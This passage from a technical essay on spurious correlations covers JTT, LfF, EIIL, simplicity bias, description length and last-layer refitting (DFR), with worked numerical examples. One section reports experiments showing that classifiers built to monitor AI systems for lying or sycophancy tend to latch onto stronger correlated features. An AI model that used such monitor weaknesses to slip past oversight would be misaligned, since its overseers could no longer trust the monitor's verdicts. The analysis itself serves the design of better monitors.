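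At the start of training the expected output is zero on every example, and each example pulls the output towards its own label with the same force, 1/2. Through the intended feature all these pulls agree, so the intended part of the output grows at rate β^c/2. Through the spurious feature, a share α pulls one way and a share 1 − α the other, which leaves a rate of β^s(2α − 1)/2. On a distinguishing example the two parts oppose each other, and the output moves towards the correct label at rate

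β^c/2 − β^s(2α − 1)/2.

When the condition holds, this is negative. The network at first gets the distinguishing examples wrong, and their loss rises above log 2, the loss of a 50/50 guess, while the loss on all other examples falls below log 2.

On Waterbirds α is 0.95, so the background would have to be more than 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 times as strong as the bird. At α = 0.75 it would have to be more than twice as strong. Yang and colleagues studied a different model, a two-layer network whose inputs are the sum of a core vector, a spurious vector and noise. With balanced classes, their formulas for the first steps of training reduce to the same inequality, with the squared lengths of the two vectors in place of β^s and β^c.

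Fazla and Hashemi's result covers only an initial period of training, whose length they don't state. It assumes an extremely wide network that processes the two features with separate weights. They also treat the strengths as unknown, so the inequality explains why the order might arise but does not predict it for a given dataset.

The model also assumes that the intended feature always matches the label, but the same derivation extends to a feature that doesn't. For the digits, the network learns colour at a rate proportional to colour's strength times 0.70 (2 × 0.85 − 1), and shape at a rate proportional to shape's strength times 0.50. It therefore learns colour faster unless shape is more than 1.4 times as strong, regardless of which feature the designers want it to use.

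### What real error sets contain

Liu and colleagues used the true groups, which JTT itself never sees, to examine the error set on Waterbirds. They report how over-represented each group is. Together with the group sizes, those figures give approximate counts:

| Group | Over-representation in error set | Images in error set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbird on land | 15.92 times | 49 of 56 |
| Landbird on water | 6.97 times | about 69 of 184 |
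| Waterbird on water | 2.40 times | about 136 of 1,057 |
| Landbird on land | 0.02 times | about 4 of 3,498 |

The error set caught about half of the 240 distinguishing examples, and more than half of its members were not distinguishing examples. Most of these were waterbirds on water. Liu and colleagues suspect that the network misclassified them because only 23% of the training images are waterbirds. These images still helped, since removing them from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Some of JTT's success on Waterbirds therefore seems to come from correcting class imbalance rather than from finding images where bird and background disagree.

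They ran the same analysis on three other datasets. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair and the spurious feature is gender. In MultiNLI, the task is to judge how two sentences relate and the spurious feature is the presence of negation words. In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic comments and the spurious feature is the mention of demographic groups. "Worst group" here means the group on which ordinary training did worst, and the size of each error set can be calculated from the other figures.

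| Dataset | Worst group's share of training data | Worst group's share of error set | Size of error set | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary → JTT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 1.2% | 19.1% | about 5% of data | 72.6% → 86.7% |
| CelebA | 0.9% | 9.4% | about 9% | 47.2% → 81.1% |
| CivilComments | 0.9% | 7.8% | about 11% | 57.4% → 69.3% |
| MultiNLI | 1.0% | 2.2% | about 30% | 67.9% → 72.6% |

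On MultiNLI the assumption barely holds. The first network got almost a third of the examples wrong, the worst group was only about twice as common among those errors as in the data, and JTT improved less than it did on the other datasets.

These numbers probably overstate how well the assumption holds, because Liu and colleagues chose datasets on which earlier work had seen spurious correlations cause poor worst-group performance. Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, object that existing studies use settings where the spurious signal is much stronger than the intended one. They cite a feature present in 97% of a class, which makes it easy to tell which examples contain it.

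Their own findings concern different examples. According to Fazla and Hashemi's summary, a small number of training examples that combine an easy spurious feature with a hard intended one can make a network rely mainly on the spurious feature, and removing them raises worst-group accuracy considerably. In a bird dataset, these might be barely visible gulls over open sea. A network that follows the background classifies them correctly, so they would never enter JTT's error set.

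Fazla and Hashemi also report a comparison that tests how far "hard" can stand in for "distinguishing". They trained networks on only the hardest 10% of each dataset, according to EL2N, a common score based on the size of a network's errors, and on a random 10%. Worst-group accuracy was as follows:

| Dataset | Hardest 10% | Random 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 88.1% | 62.2% |
| Coloured digits | 52.7% | 1.8% |
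| MetaShift | 35.2% | 66.0% |
| UrbanCars-B | 28.5% | 51.1% |

Choosing hard examples helped a great deal on Waterbirds and the coloured digits but hurt on MetaShift and UrbanCars-B. Training on hard examples alone can fail for other reasons, such as the examples being unrepresentative of their class, so the drop isn't a clean measure of how many were distinguishing. Still, it is evidence against using difficulty as a general substitute for group labels. None of these works estimates how often the assumption holds across datasets that weren't selected for having a strong spurious feature.

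### No errors to collect

When the bird and the background are completely correlated and the labels contain no noise, a network that has learned either feature makes no errors. A briefly trained network still misclassifies some images, but these are difficult for other reasons, and upweighting them does not favor the bird over the background. This fits JTT's 26.5% on Waterbirds without its two small groups.

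Label noise makes matters worse. Suppose that shape and colour both match the label in the same 85% of examples and both fail in the other 15%. Upweighting the errors by 5.67 makes both features no better than chance at predicting the label, so the second network can't learn from either.

LfF's performance declines well before that point. As the share of coloured digits that fit the correlation rose from 95% to 99.5%, its accuracy on a balanced test set fell from 85.4% to 63.4%. Accuracy under ordinary training fell much further, from 77.6% to 35.3%, so the few examples that broke the correlation still helped LfF.

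Errors can also run out even when distinguishing examples exist. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *Out of Spuriousity*, point out that a network with close to 100% training accuracy makes too few errors, so methods that depend on errors need access to the training run and cannot repair a finished model directly. They also state that misclassified examples are not guaranteed to be distinguishing examples. They instead cluster the finished network's internal representations, hypothesizing that examples with the same spurious feature lie close together. This removes the need to stop training early but still requires distinguishing examples in the training data.

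### The intended feature comes first

Creager and colleagues tested this assumption on the coloured digits by varying how many labels they flipped, while keeping colour matched to the label 85% of the time on average. When they flipped more than 20% of labels, shape was the weaker predictor, the first network learned colour, and EIIL matched or beat IRM with the real environments. When they flipped fewer than 10%, shape was the stronger predictor and the first network learned it. Ordinary training then did well and EIIL failed. When they substituted a hand-coded first network that used only colour, EIIL did well however many labels were flipped, so the earlier failure was caused by what the first network had learned.

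Reweighting gives the same result in the digit example. With 5% of labels flipped, shape matches the label 95% of the time, so a network that follows shape is already a good model. Upweighting its errors by a factor of 0.95/0.05 = 19 leaves shape at chance and colour at 85%.

The damage depends on the intended feature predicting the label imperfectly. In Nam and colleagues' swapped tasks, the label always matched the intended property, so a network that had learned that property would have had almost no errors to upweight.

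### Both features at once

Suppose the first digit network gives shape and colour equal weight. It is right when both match the label, wrong when neither does, and right half the time when only one does. Its errors make up 0.0375 + (0.1125 + 0.2125)/2 = 0.20 of the data. Upweighting them by 0.80/0.20 = 4 lowers colour's match rate from 85% to 73% and shape's from 75% to 57%, so colour's lead over shape grows from 10 points to 16. If colour is the spurious feature, the repair has made the problem worse, because a network that uses both features equally makes more errors where only the stronger feature matches the label than where only the weaker one does.

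Guarantees for these methods therefore require some difference in how fast the features are learned. Creager and colleagues show that EIIL is guaranteed to find the most informative environments only if the first network ignores the intended feature, although EIIL still helped on Waterbirds, where the first network used a mixture of the intended and spurious features. Yang and colleagues' separation result requires K > k + |ξ|, where K is the size of the majority groups, k is the size of the minority groups, and ξ is the effect of noise on the output.

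In *ProME*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) score each example by how much closer its representation is to its own class average than to the other class's average. They prove that low scores mark distinguishing examples if the two features are sufficiently distinguishable. ProME then splits the data at the median score, so even with a perfect ranking, only a tenth of the images in the low-scoring half of Waterbirds would be distinguishing examples.

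### Mislabelled examples

Networks also learn mislabelled examples late. Nam and colleagues cite this finding in support of LfF because it shows the same preference for easy patterns, but it also means that an example learned late may just be mislabelled.

The digit table hides the problem, because there colour depends on the label after the noise. In photographs the background usually goes with the real object, and an annotator's mistake comes afterwards. Suppose 5% of images have a mismatched background, as in Waterbirds, and annotators independently get 5% of labels wrong. A network that follows the background errs on two kinds of image:

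- mismatched background, correct label: 0.05 × 0.95 = 4.75%
- matching background, wrong label: 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75%

Half the error set is mislabelled. Upweighting the error set until the background predicts the label no better than chance lowers the rate at which the bird matches the label from 95% to about 75%. The labels have to be cleaner when fewer images have a mismatched background. If only 0.5% of the images had one, 91% of the error set would be mislabelled and the bird would match the label 54% of the time.

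### When inferred groups suffice

*When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) gives two necessary criteria for methods like EIIL, which look for features whose link to the label is constant across inferred groups. It assumes that the intended and spurious features are independent once the label is fixed.

"Falsity exposure" requires that if any function of the spurious features has the same link with the label in all groups, it carries no information about the label. This can fail with just two spurious features. Suppose one matches the label 90% of the time and the other 80%, independently of each other once the label is fixed. A first network that has learned both will follow the stronger one whenever they disagree, so its errors are the 10% of examples where the stronger one fails. The weaker feature matches the label in 80% of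 the errors and 80% of the other examples, so its link with the label is the same in both groups. Chen, Xiong and colleagues prove that the best classifier under an invariance requirement uses this weaker feature.

"Label balance" requires every group to have the same proportions of labels. On MultiNLI, the two groups that EIIL inferred had 2.87 and 0.17 examples of one label for each example of another. If the meaning of a sentence pair favours the first label by three to one, the probability of that label is about 90% in one group and about 34% in the other. The link between meaning and label differs between the groups, so the search for invariance would penalise the feature the designers want.

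Dividing the data into majority and minority groups meets both criteria on the standard coloured digits, where the labels are evenly split and the one spurious feature has two values. A good score on that benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on data with several spurious features or uneven errors. Chen, Xiong and colleagues' method stratifies the first network's predictions and reweights the labels within each group to meet both criteria, but it still requires the first network to have captured the spurious features.

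### Checking the assumption without group labels

Anyone can check parts of the assumption by computing the label proportions in an error set or seeing whether early outputs fall into distinct clusters. SPARE can run without a group-labeled validation set. Yang and colleagues applied it to Restricted ImageNet, a collection of photographs with no previously known spurious correlation, and report finding one.

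Distinct clusters show that the network learned some feature early, but not whether that feature is unwanted. The assumption is true in one of Lin and colleagues' two stories about digits and false in the other, yet both have the same pooled data, so loss curves, error sets and clusters would look the same apart from randomness in training. Falsity exposure can't be tested either without the values of the spurious features. Creager and colleagues suggest choosing a first network whose accuracy drops sharply on validation data with the expected kind of shift, but the designers lack such data.

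Researchers can directly check which feature a network learns first if they can separate the features by hand. Fazla and Hashemi split images of landbirds on land into bird and background, and recorded a network's outputs for each part every few epochs. The response to the background settled much faster than the response to the bird. This check needs no distinguishing examples, so it would work even under complete correlation, but someone must know which part of the picture is the intended feature.

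## Assuming simplicity tells the features apart

When the intended and spurious features are completely correlated, they match the labels equally well, so a method has to choose between them by comparing the features themselves. Researchers often use simplicity for this, but they draw opposite conclusions from it.

One view is that the intended rule is the simplest rule that fits the data, so a learner that prefers simple rules will find it. This view applies Occam's razor to machine learning. Neural networks tend to fit their training data with relatively simple functions, which is called simplicity bias. According to Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, many researchers regard this bias as the key to networks' success on new data. The other view is that the simplest rule is probably the shortcut. For example, "water in the background means waterbird"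 is a simpler rule than any rule about beaks and feet. On this view, a repair should steer the network away from the rule that is easiest to learn. JTT and LfF rely on a version of this view when they treat the feature learned first as the unwanted one.

The training data cannot show whether the simpler feature is the spurious one. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) built a training set of small drawings in which colour and shape are completely correlated. The same images with the same labels could train a network to name colours or to name shapes. A preference for colour, which Scimeca and colleagues estimate to be the simpler feature, is right for naming colours and wrong for naming shapes.

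### Simplicity as description length

A common way to make "simple" precise is to count the bits needed to write a rule down. The Kolmogorov complexity of a rule is the length of the shortest program that computes it. The minimum description length principle adds the cost of the rule's mistakes. Suppose a sender wants to transmit the labels to someone who already has the inputs. The sender transmits a rule, then whatever extra information the receiver needs to recover each label. The total length is

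L(rule) + sum over examples of −log₂ P(label | input, rule)

A label takes 0 bits to encode if the rule gives it probability 1, 1 bit at probability 0.5, and 4.3 bits at probability 0.05. The best rule has the smallest total number of bits.

The first term depends on the language in which the sender writes the rule. In a language with a built-in word for "waterbird", the intended rule for Waterbirds is one word long. In a language that has only arithmetic on pixels, a rule about blue backgrounds is short and a rule about birds is very long. A standard theorem limits this effect. Switching between any two general-purpose programming languages changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator between them. But that number can be thousands of bits, more than enough to change which of two particular rules is shorter.

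For a neural network, the architecture, starting weights and training procedure together serve as the language. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) note in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* that a rule's description length depends on the learner, because a learning algorithm can have arbitrary knowledge of the task built in. They suggest that pretraining on varied data shortens the description of the intended rule. The intended rule can therefore be the simplest for one network but not for another on the same task.

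### How many exceptions pay for a longer rule

An invented example shows how the two terms trade off. Suppose the shortcut takes 20 bits to describe and gives the wrong answer on 5% of examples, while the intended rule takes 500 bits and is never wrong. If the shortcut gives its answer a probability of 95%, each exception costs 4.32 bits and each ordinary example 0.074 bits. The average is

0.05 × 4.32 + 0.95 × 0.074 ≈ 0.286 bits per example.

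The intended rule costs 480 bits more to describe but saves 0.286 bits on every example, so it wins beyond 480/0.286 ≈ 1,680 examples.

| Training examples | Shortcut, total bits | Intended rule, total bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 49 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 306 | 500 |
| 1,680 | 501 | 500 |
| 5,000 | 1,452 | 500 |

If only 0.5% of examples were exceptions, the crossover would move to about 10,600 examples. The number of exceptions at the crossover would change much less, from about 84 to about 53. Whether the longer rule is favored therefore depends mainly on the number of exceptions, not their share of the data.

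Under complete correlation, both rules predict every label, so neither needs extra bits to encode exceptions. The totals stay at 20 bits for the shortcut and 500 for the intended rule whatever the size of the training set, so a preference for short descriptions always selects the shortcut. If the lengths were reversed, it would always select the intended rule. The choice depends entirely on the lengths of the rules, which depend on the language used to describe them.

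### More data can help or hurt

Marty and colleagues tested whether networks switch rules where this calculation predicts. The networks had to judge whether a handwritten digit was below 5. Each image came from one of two environments. The digit's colour matched the label in one environment, and this match was reversed in the other.

In their first scenario, one environment supplied three quarters of the data, so colour predicted the label 75% of the time, while the digit predicted it perfectly. Networks relied on colour when trained on few images and on the digit when trained on many, as in the invented example.

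In the second scenario, the environments were equally common, so colour alone was useless. Marty and colleagues also flipped 15% of the labels, which limited any rule based on the digit to 85% accuracy. The last column of pixels in each image held a watermark, one of 50 patterns specific to its environment. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could identify the environment and then use the colour to predict every label correctly, including the flipped ones. Networks relied most on the digit at intermediate sample sizes. With more data they switched to the watermark and colour, a rule that would fail in any new environment.

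Extending the invented numbers shows both effects. Suppose the shortcut errs on 25% of examples, the intended rule errs on 15% because of label noise, and a third rule takes 5,000 bits, relies on unreliable cues and never errs. Encoding the errors takes 0.811, 0.610 and 0 bits per example, respectively. The shortcut gives the shortest total description up to about 2,400 examples, the intended rule between 2,400 and 7,400, and the third rule beyond that. Collecting more data is therefore the right advice when the dataset has fewer than 2,400 examples, but past 7,400 it only strengthens the preference for the third rule. A designer who sees only the training data can't tell whether the dataset is below or above that range, because each switch looks like an improvement in fit.

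Across the settings that Marty and colleagues tried, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. This strongly supports the theory, though only for networks with two hidden layers and images 32 pixels wide. Near the switching points, the networks blended features, whereas the theory predicts that they drop one for the other.

The predictions also require shifted data. To estimate the description length of a rule, Marty and colleagues trained networks on datasets in which they had shuffled every feature except one. They then added up how much worse each network predicted new examples during training than afterward. By this measure, a feature is simple if a network can learn it from few examples. But anyone who can shuffle the features separately can already produce examples that tell them apart.

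### Simplicity as size

Simplicity has other formal measures besides description length. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) study ridge regression, which fits a linear model while penalising large weights. They link the simplicity of a spurious feature to the largest eigenvalue of its covariance, which is the feature's variance along the direction where it varies most.

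In Bombari and Mondelli's setting, the label depends only on the intended feature and noise, and the intended and spurious features are partly correlated. On average, the model relies on the spurious feature only when it is trained with a penalty. They prove that the penalty with the lowest test loss lies in a range where this reliance is positive and still increases with the penalty. A researcher who tunes the penalty on ordinary validation data will therefore choose a model that uses the spurious feature.

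When the spurious feature is completely correlated with the intended one, reliance on it is never zero. Suppose the intended feature is a number x, the spurious feature always equals s times x, and the label equals x. Infinitely many pairs of weights fit perfectly, and a very small penalty on the squared weights selects the pair with the smallest sum of squares, which is 1/(1 + s²) on the intended feature and s/(1 + s²) on the spurious one. The spurious feature then contributes a share s²/(1 + s²) of the output, which is half at s = 1 and 90% at s = 3. Rescaling one input can therefore change which feature the model mostly uses, even though the input's meaning stays the same.

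### What networks choose when the cues are equally valid

Scimeca and colleagues trained three kinds of image network on datasets in which colour, scale, shape and orientation all predicted the label perfectly, then tested them on images in which the four cues disagreed. All three kinds relied much more on colour than on the other cues. With three classes, the predictions of a network that used only colour would match the colour every time and each of the other cues 33.3% of the time. Two of the three kinds came close to this pattern. The third, a ResNet, also used scale, shape and orientation to some extent, in that order. These results hardly changed over ten runs with different starting weights.

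They estimated each cue's complexity by looking for the smallest ResNet that could learn it with under 1% training error. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600. Orientation needed more than 273,000, the largest size they tried. The ResNet favoured the cues in the same order, simplest first. They argue that far more settings of a network's weights compute simple functions than complex ones, so training is more likely to end at a simple one. They also observe that this tendency is the usual explanation for why networks generalise well, and that it becomes harmful when the simple cue stops working.

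Removing the cue a network relies on most does not necessarily make it use the intended one. When Scimeca and colleagues left colour out of the predictive cues, networks relied on scale instead. In a set of face photographs where ethnicity, gender and age were equally predictive, the networks generally relied on ethnicity. When ethnicity no longer predicted the label, they relied on gender. If the intended feature were age, a method that steered away from the simplest cue would have to do so twice, and it would need a criterion for when to stop.

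*Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (Du, 2023) shows simplicity bias helping in one task and hurting in another. Du combined photographs with handwritten digits. In the first task, the label was the object in the photograph, and one digit appeared only with automobiles and cats while another appeared only with trucks and dogs. The network used the digit to narrow the choice to two labels and the photograph to choose between them. When Du paired a dog with the digit that had gone with automobiles and cats, the network classified it as a cat 99% of the time. Accuracy over all pairings was about 49%. In another task, where the digit determined the label and the photographs were the coarser, spurious cue, accuracy was 99%.

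A later repair may not fully undo the preference. Du retrained the last layer of the first network on data with the digits and photographs freely mixed. Accuracy rose to 68%, compared with 88% for a network trained on photographs alone. This suggests the earlier layers had lost some information about the objects.

### Changing the network changes the choice

If simplicity depends on the learner, a different learner should favor different features. Teney and colleagues tested this by changing the activation function, the formula a network applies to the output of each unit. Most networks use ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, or a smooth variant of it. Earlier work had traced much of networks' simplicity bias to ReLU. Teney and colleagues instead learned the function with an outer training loop, which repeatedly trained a new network and adjusted the function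 to improve results on validation data.

In one experiment, each image was a collage of a handwritten digit and a photograph, both of which predicted one of ten classes. A ReLU network relied entirely on the digit, and when only the photograph was informative, its accuracy was no better than the 10% from guessing. With an activation function designed for photographs, the same small network relied much more on the photograph. Another activation function shifted it towards the digit. The training images and labels were the same each time.

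The result shows that gradient descent doesn't have to produce a preference for the digit. But it doesn't provide a repair without shifted data, because Teney and colleagues designed each function on a validation set in which only one half of the collage was informative. The effect also faded with long training, and without early stopping the networks ended up relying mainly on the simple feature.

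Their other experiments are evidence against any general rule about how much to prefer simplicity. On standard image classification, the search recovered functions close to those already in use, so the usual bias suits those tasks. On 16 tabular datasets, the complexity that gave the best accuracy was low for some and high for others.

### Measuring the strength of 37 text features

A set of experiments on language models in 2026 directly measured which of two correlated features a classifier uses, instead of relying on the idea of simplicity. The experimenters chose 37 features of text, such as being in Spanish, containing source code, hedging claims, including the word "walnut", or stating something false. For each pair of features, they trained a classifier on texts in which the two were completely correlated and tested it on texts in which the correlation was reversed. For example, a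 classifier trained to separate Spanish code from English prose was tested on Spanish prose and English code, and it sorted them by language. Of the possible pairs, 663 were workable, and each could be correlated in two directions, which gave 1,326 comparisons.

The main model was Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. The experimenters built classifiers from it by fine-tuning, which adjusts all the model's weights, and by training linear probes, which leave the model unchanged and fit a simple classifier to its internal activations. The margin of a contest was the average log-odds with which the classifier followed one feature over the other on the held-out texts. They then gave each feature a single number s, its strength, so that

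margin of A over B ≈ s(A) − s(B)

This works like a chess rating. If language beats code by 6 units and code beats hedging by 3, language should beat hedging by about 9.

To test the ratings, the experimenters left out one pair at a time, computed the strengths from the rest, and predicted the missing result. This predicted the winner correctly for 92.4% of pairs under fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes. Predictions from text length and topic were at or barely above chance. A predictor based on the words in the texts was right about 67% of the time.

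Language and "leetspeak", which replaces letters with digits, were among the strongest features. Lying, sycophancy, harmful advice and a writer calling itself an AI were among the weakest. In one contest, the training texts were either emotional and false or unemotional and true. The fine-tuned classifier was then given an emotional passage that was true and an unemotional one in which every sentence was absurdly false. It sorted both by tone, putting the false passage with the unemotional, true texts at log-odds of 5.6, or about 270 to 1.

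Suppose someone builds a classifier to monitor an AI system for sycophancy, but every available example of a sycophantic reply was addressed to a user seeking validation. If the user's need for validation is the stronger feature, the classifier will detect that instead and miss sycophancy towards everyone else.

### Why probes and fine-tuning differ

For probes, strength has a simple explanation. Suppose feature A moves a text's average activation by +a or −a, and feature B moves it by +b or −b. In training, one class sits at a + b and the other at −a − b, so the probe points along a + b. On a held-out text at a − b, the probe's score is

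(a − b) · (a + b) = |a|² − |b|²

The feature that moves the activations further is stronger. Strength depends on squared size, as in the regression example, and in the experiments the size of the activation difference predicted strength in probes well.

It predicted strength under fine-tuning less well, especially for features that consist of a single planted word or string. The experimenters suspect that fine-tuning can teach a model to attend to one informative word that hardly affects the average over a passage. The probe and fine-tuning rankings had a rank correlation of only 0.63, so a feature's strength depends partly on how the classifier is built. Rankings were more stable across models, with correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 for probes and 0.82 to 0.92 for fine-tuning.

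A feature's strength can also vary in other ways under fine-tuning. The model learned mood when confident texts were happy and hedged texts were sad, but it learned confidence when the pairing was reversed. The experimenters could not explain which pairs of features behave this way. When two features were nearly equal in strength, about 40% of fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave the same answer to almost every input. The ranking also did not extend straightforwardly from two correlated features to six.

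Making the weaker feature more obvious, such as by turning every sentence into a lie, moved the margin by about 3.7 units under fine-tuning and 0.22 with probes. That was often enough to change which feature the fine-tuned model followed when the two were close in strength, but not when one was much stronger. Adding labelled counterexamples helped more, and the effect depended on their number rather than their share of the data, roughly as the description-length calculation predicts. Adding a whole category of texts that distinguish the features, such as Spanish prose labelled as prose, led to correct answers on the remaining category for 69% of pairs. This consistently failed when the strength gap exceeded about 12.7 units, mostly for behaviours like lying.

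An AI system carried out most of the experiments from a human's designs, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The experimenters think at least one conclusion is more likely than not to be wrong, though they put the chance that the overall story is correct at about 80%. They worry most about the texts, which one language model wrote and another checked, with only spot checks by a person. The broad finding that the winning features follow a consistent ranking is more reliable than the exact figures, because it reappeared in several models and training methods.

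### Strength as a guide

Measured strength is a better predictor of what a model will learn than intuitive simplicity. A program that checks for the word "walnut" is far shorter than one that recognises Spanish, yet language is one of the strongest features. It is less clear whether measured strength is also a better predictor than description length in the learner's own terms. Marty and colleagues measure how few examples a network needs to learn a feature. That number may track strength closely, but neither project tested this.

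Strength also has a practical advantage. Measuring it requires texts in which one feature appears without the other, but the leave-one-out test shows that these texts can come from other pairs of features. A team that wants to detect lies could see from existing contests that lying usually loses to other features, and so avoid collecting all its lies from one source. The team would still have to think of the competing feature, since only features that someone has listed and tested have ratings.

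Strength, like simplicity, does not show which feature is intended, since the ratings are the same whether the task is to detect lies or to detect leetspeak. In safety monitoring, the intended features have so far proved weak, which could justify a rule of rejecting the stronger feature, but that justification relies on knowing what safety monitors are for. The rule also doesn't identify the intended feature among the many weak ones in a text that a classifier could use.

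The experimenters could supply the missing information without new examples by naming the intended feature in the prompt. For instance, they told the model to classify passages by how many specific figures they contained and to ignore everything else, then fine-tuned it on the same completely correlated texts. This moved the classifier towards the named feature in the large majority of cases, and usually did so when the classifier had been favouring a different feature. With a 27-billion-parameter model, the method worked fairly well even for lying. The classifier relied less on some of the strongest features when they were named, perhaps because its reliance on them had little room to grow.

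Naming the intended feature in an instruction had almost no effect on probes, even when the instruction came before the passage. The instruction changed the model's answers but barely changed its representation of the text, which is all a probe uses. Where naming works, the model must already have the concept, and the designer must be able to put the intended feature into words.

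## Assuming a small sample in which the features disagree

Designers can show the intended feature with examples instead of describing it in words. They might photograph a few hundred birds in unusual habitats, or paste images of birds into photos of those habitats. A method that assumes such a sample still uses a small amount of shifted data, which directly supplies the information that the training set lacks.

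The sample size needed depends on the task. Teaching a network what a waterbird looks like takes many images. Reweighting features the network already has can take a few hundred, and choosing between two finished classifiers can take fewer than ten.

### Refitting the last layer

A ResNet-50 turns each image into 2,048 numbers, and its last layer combines them into a score for each label. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), the method that Kirichenko and colleagues propose, keeps the numbers and changes how the network combines them:

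1. Train a network in the ordinary way on the whole training set.
2. Draw a second sample with equally many examples from every group, by keeping all of the smallest group and a random selection of the others.
3. Discard the last layer, run the sample through the rest of the network and record the 2,048 numbers for each image.
4. Fit a new last layer to these numbers by logistic regression, with a penalty that sets many weights to zero.
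5. Repeat the draw and the fit ten times and average the weights.

For Waterbirds, the balanced sample comes from the validation set. The smallest groups there have 133 images each, so each fit uses only 532 images to learn 2,048 weights. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy was 87.7% instead of 92.9%.

An invented example shows why the refit works. Let b be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, let g be +1 for a water background and −1 for land, and suppose ordinary training produced the score 2b + 3g. A waterbird on land scores 2 − 3 = −1, so it is misclassified as a landbird. In the balanced sample, g is +1 equally often for both kinds of bird and doesn't help predict which one is shown, so the refit moves its weight towards zero and keeps the weight on b. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a real Waterbirds network's score for an image was roughly the sum of its scores for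 the bird alone and the background alone, much as in this example.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent on four datasets. Group DRO, unlike DFR, needs group labels for the whole training set.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | DFR | Group DRO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 |

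Average accuracy, with the groups weighted as in training, fell from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA. Some loss is expected because the spurious feature helps on data that resemble the training set.

DFR assumes that the network already encodes the intended feature in a form that a weighted sum can extract, and that the designers know the spurious feature well enough to balance the sample on it.

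### Whether the network has the intended feature

Kirichenko and colleagues tested the first premise by deleting both small groups from the Waterbirds training set before training the network. They then refitted the last layer on a balanced sample of 56 images per group, which included the deleted images. Worst-group accuracy rose from 31.9% to 89.9%. It rose from 8.4% to 66.5% in a version of CivilComments where all toxic comments, and no others, mentioned a demographic group. Networks trained under complete correlation therefore still encoded much of the information needed to use the intended feature.

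For Waterbirds, though, the network probably got most of that information from its earlier training on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs that includes many birds. When Kirichenko and colleagues fitted a last layer to the ImageNet network without first training that network on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was already 88.7%. When they skipped ImageNet instead, DFR reached only 53.9%. DFR depended less on ImageNet for CelebA, which has many more training images, and reached 85.0% without it.

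Experiments without pretraining show more clearly what complete correlation does. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half, which was the spurious feature. The bottom half defined the label and showed a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck, depending on the dataset. Under complete correlation, all three networks had 0% worst-group accuracy. To find out what the networks had learned about the bottom half, Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer on balanced data, and did the same for networks trained on the top half alone.

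The networks originally trained on only the top half still reached 92.5% for the digits, 92.1% for the clothes and 61.4% for the vehicles. Training on whole images raised the figure for digits to 99% but made little difference to the other two. So for cars and trucks, the network had learned almost nothing about the intended feature beyond what it would have learned from reading digits. When even 1% of the training set consisted of distinguishing examples, the refit recovered the intended feature well in all three cases.

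A few hundred images are too few to teach a network a feature it lacks. Retraining every layer from scratch on the balanced Waterbirds sample gave a worst-group accuracy of 35.6%. A very large sample doesn't help much either if only the last layer can change. ImageNet networks tend to classify by texture, so Kirichenko and colleagues took one and refitted its last layer on 1.2 million images with scrambled textures. On pictures where shape and texture conflict, the share of its decisions that followed shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. A network trained from scratch on the scrambled images followed shape 81.4% of the time.

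### Skin lesions with coloured patches

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied DFR to photographs of skin lesions, which a network had to classify as benign or malignant. Nearly half of the benign cases show a coloured patch stuck to the patient's skin, and no malignant case does. To get a balanced sample, they pasted patches onto 60 malignant validation images, and onto 479 test images to measure the result. Accuracy in per cent was as follows:

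| Group | Ordinary training | DFR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |

Le and colleagues report a 21-point improvement in worst-group accuracy. They define the worst group as the one on which ordinary training did worst, which was malignant lesions without a patch, but a different group was the worst after the refit. Under the usual definition the gain is 13 points, from 64.4% to 77.7%, and the share of benign lesions without a patch that the model called malignant rose from 5.7% to 22.3%.

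Le and colleagues then used activation maps to see which parts of an image individual units in the network respond to. Some units responded only to the lesion and some only to the patch, and DFR gave the patch-only units a weight of zero. Others responded to the lesion when it appeared alone but to the patch when there was one, and DFR kept some of these. A new last layer can change the weight of such a unit but cannot separate its response to the lesion from its response to the patch. Le and colleagues caution that activation maps may be inaccurate.

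The ordinary network did equally well on malignant lesions with and without a pasted patch. If it had treated the pasted patches as a sign of a benign lesion, they should have lowered its accuracy. Its weakness on malignant lesions may therefore come mainly from their rarity, at 12% of the training images. After the refit, accuracy was 13 points higher with a pasted patch than without one, so the patch affected the result. One possible explanation is that the refit learned to treat pasting as a sign of malignancy, because pasted patches may look different from real ones and every pasted patch in the balanced sample was on a malignant lesion.

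This sample was also balanced only for patches. Le and colleagues cite another melanoma classifier that was sensitive to surgical ink markings, which are common around suspicious lesions. Balancing for patches would leave the link between ink and malignancy intact. Balancing for both patches and ink takes eight groups instead of four, and each further yes-or-no feature doubles the number of groups. With 133 images per group, as in Waterbirds, balancing for one spurious feature takes 532 images, and balancing for five takes 8,512.

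### The balance of the sample

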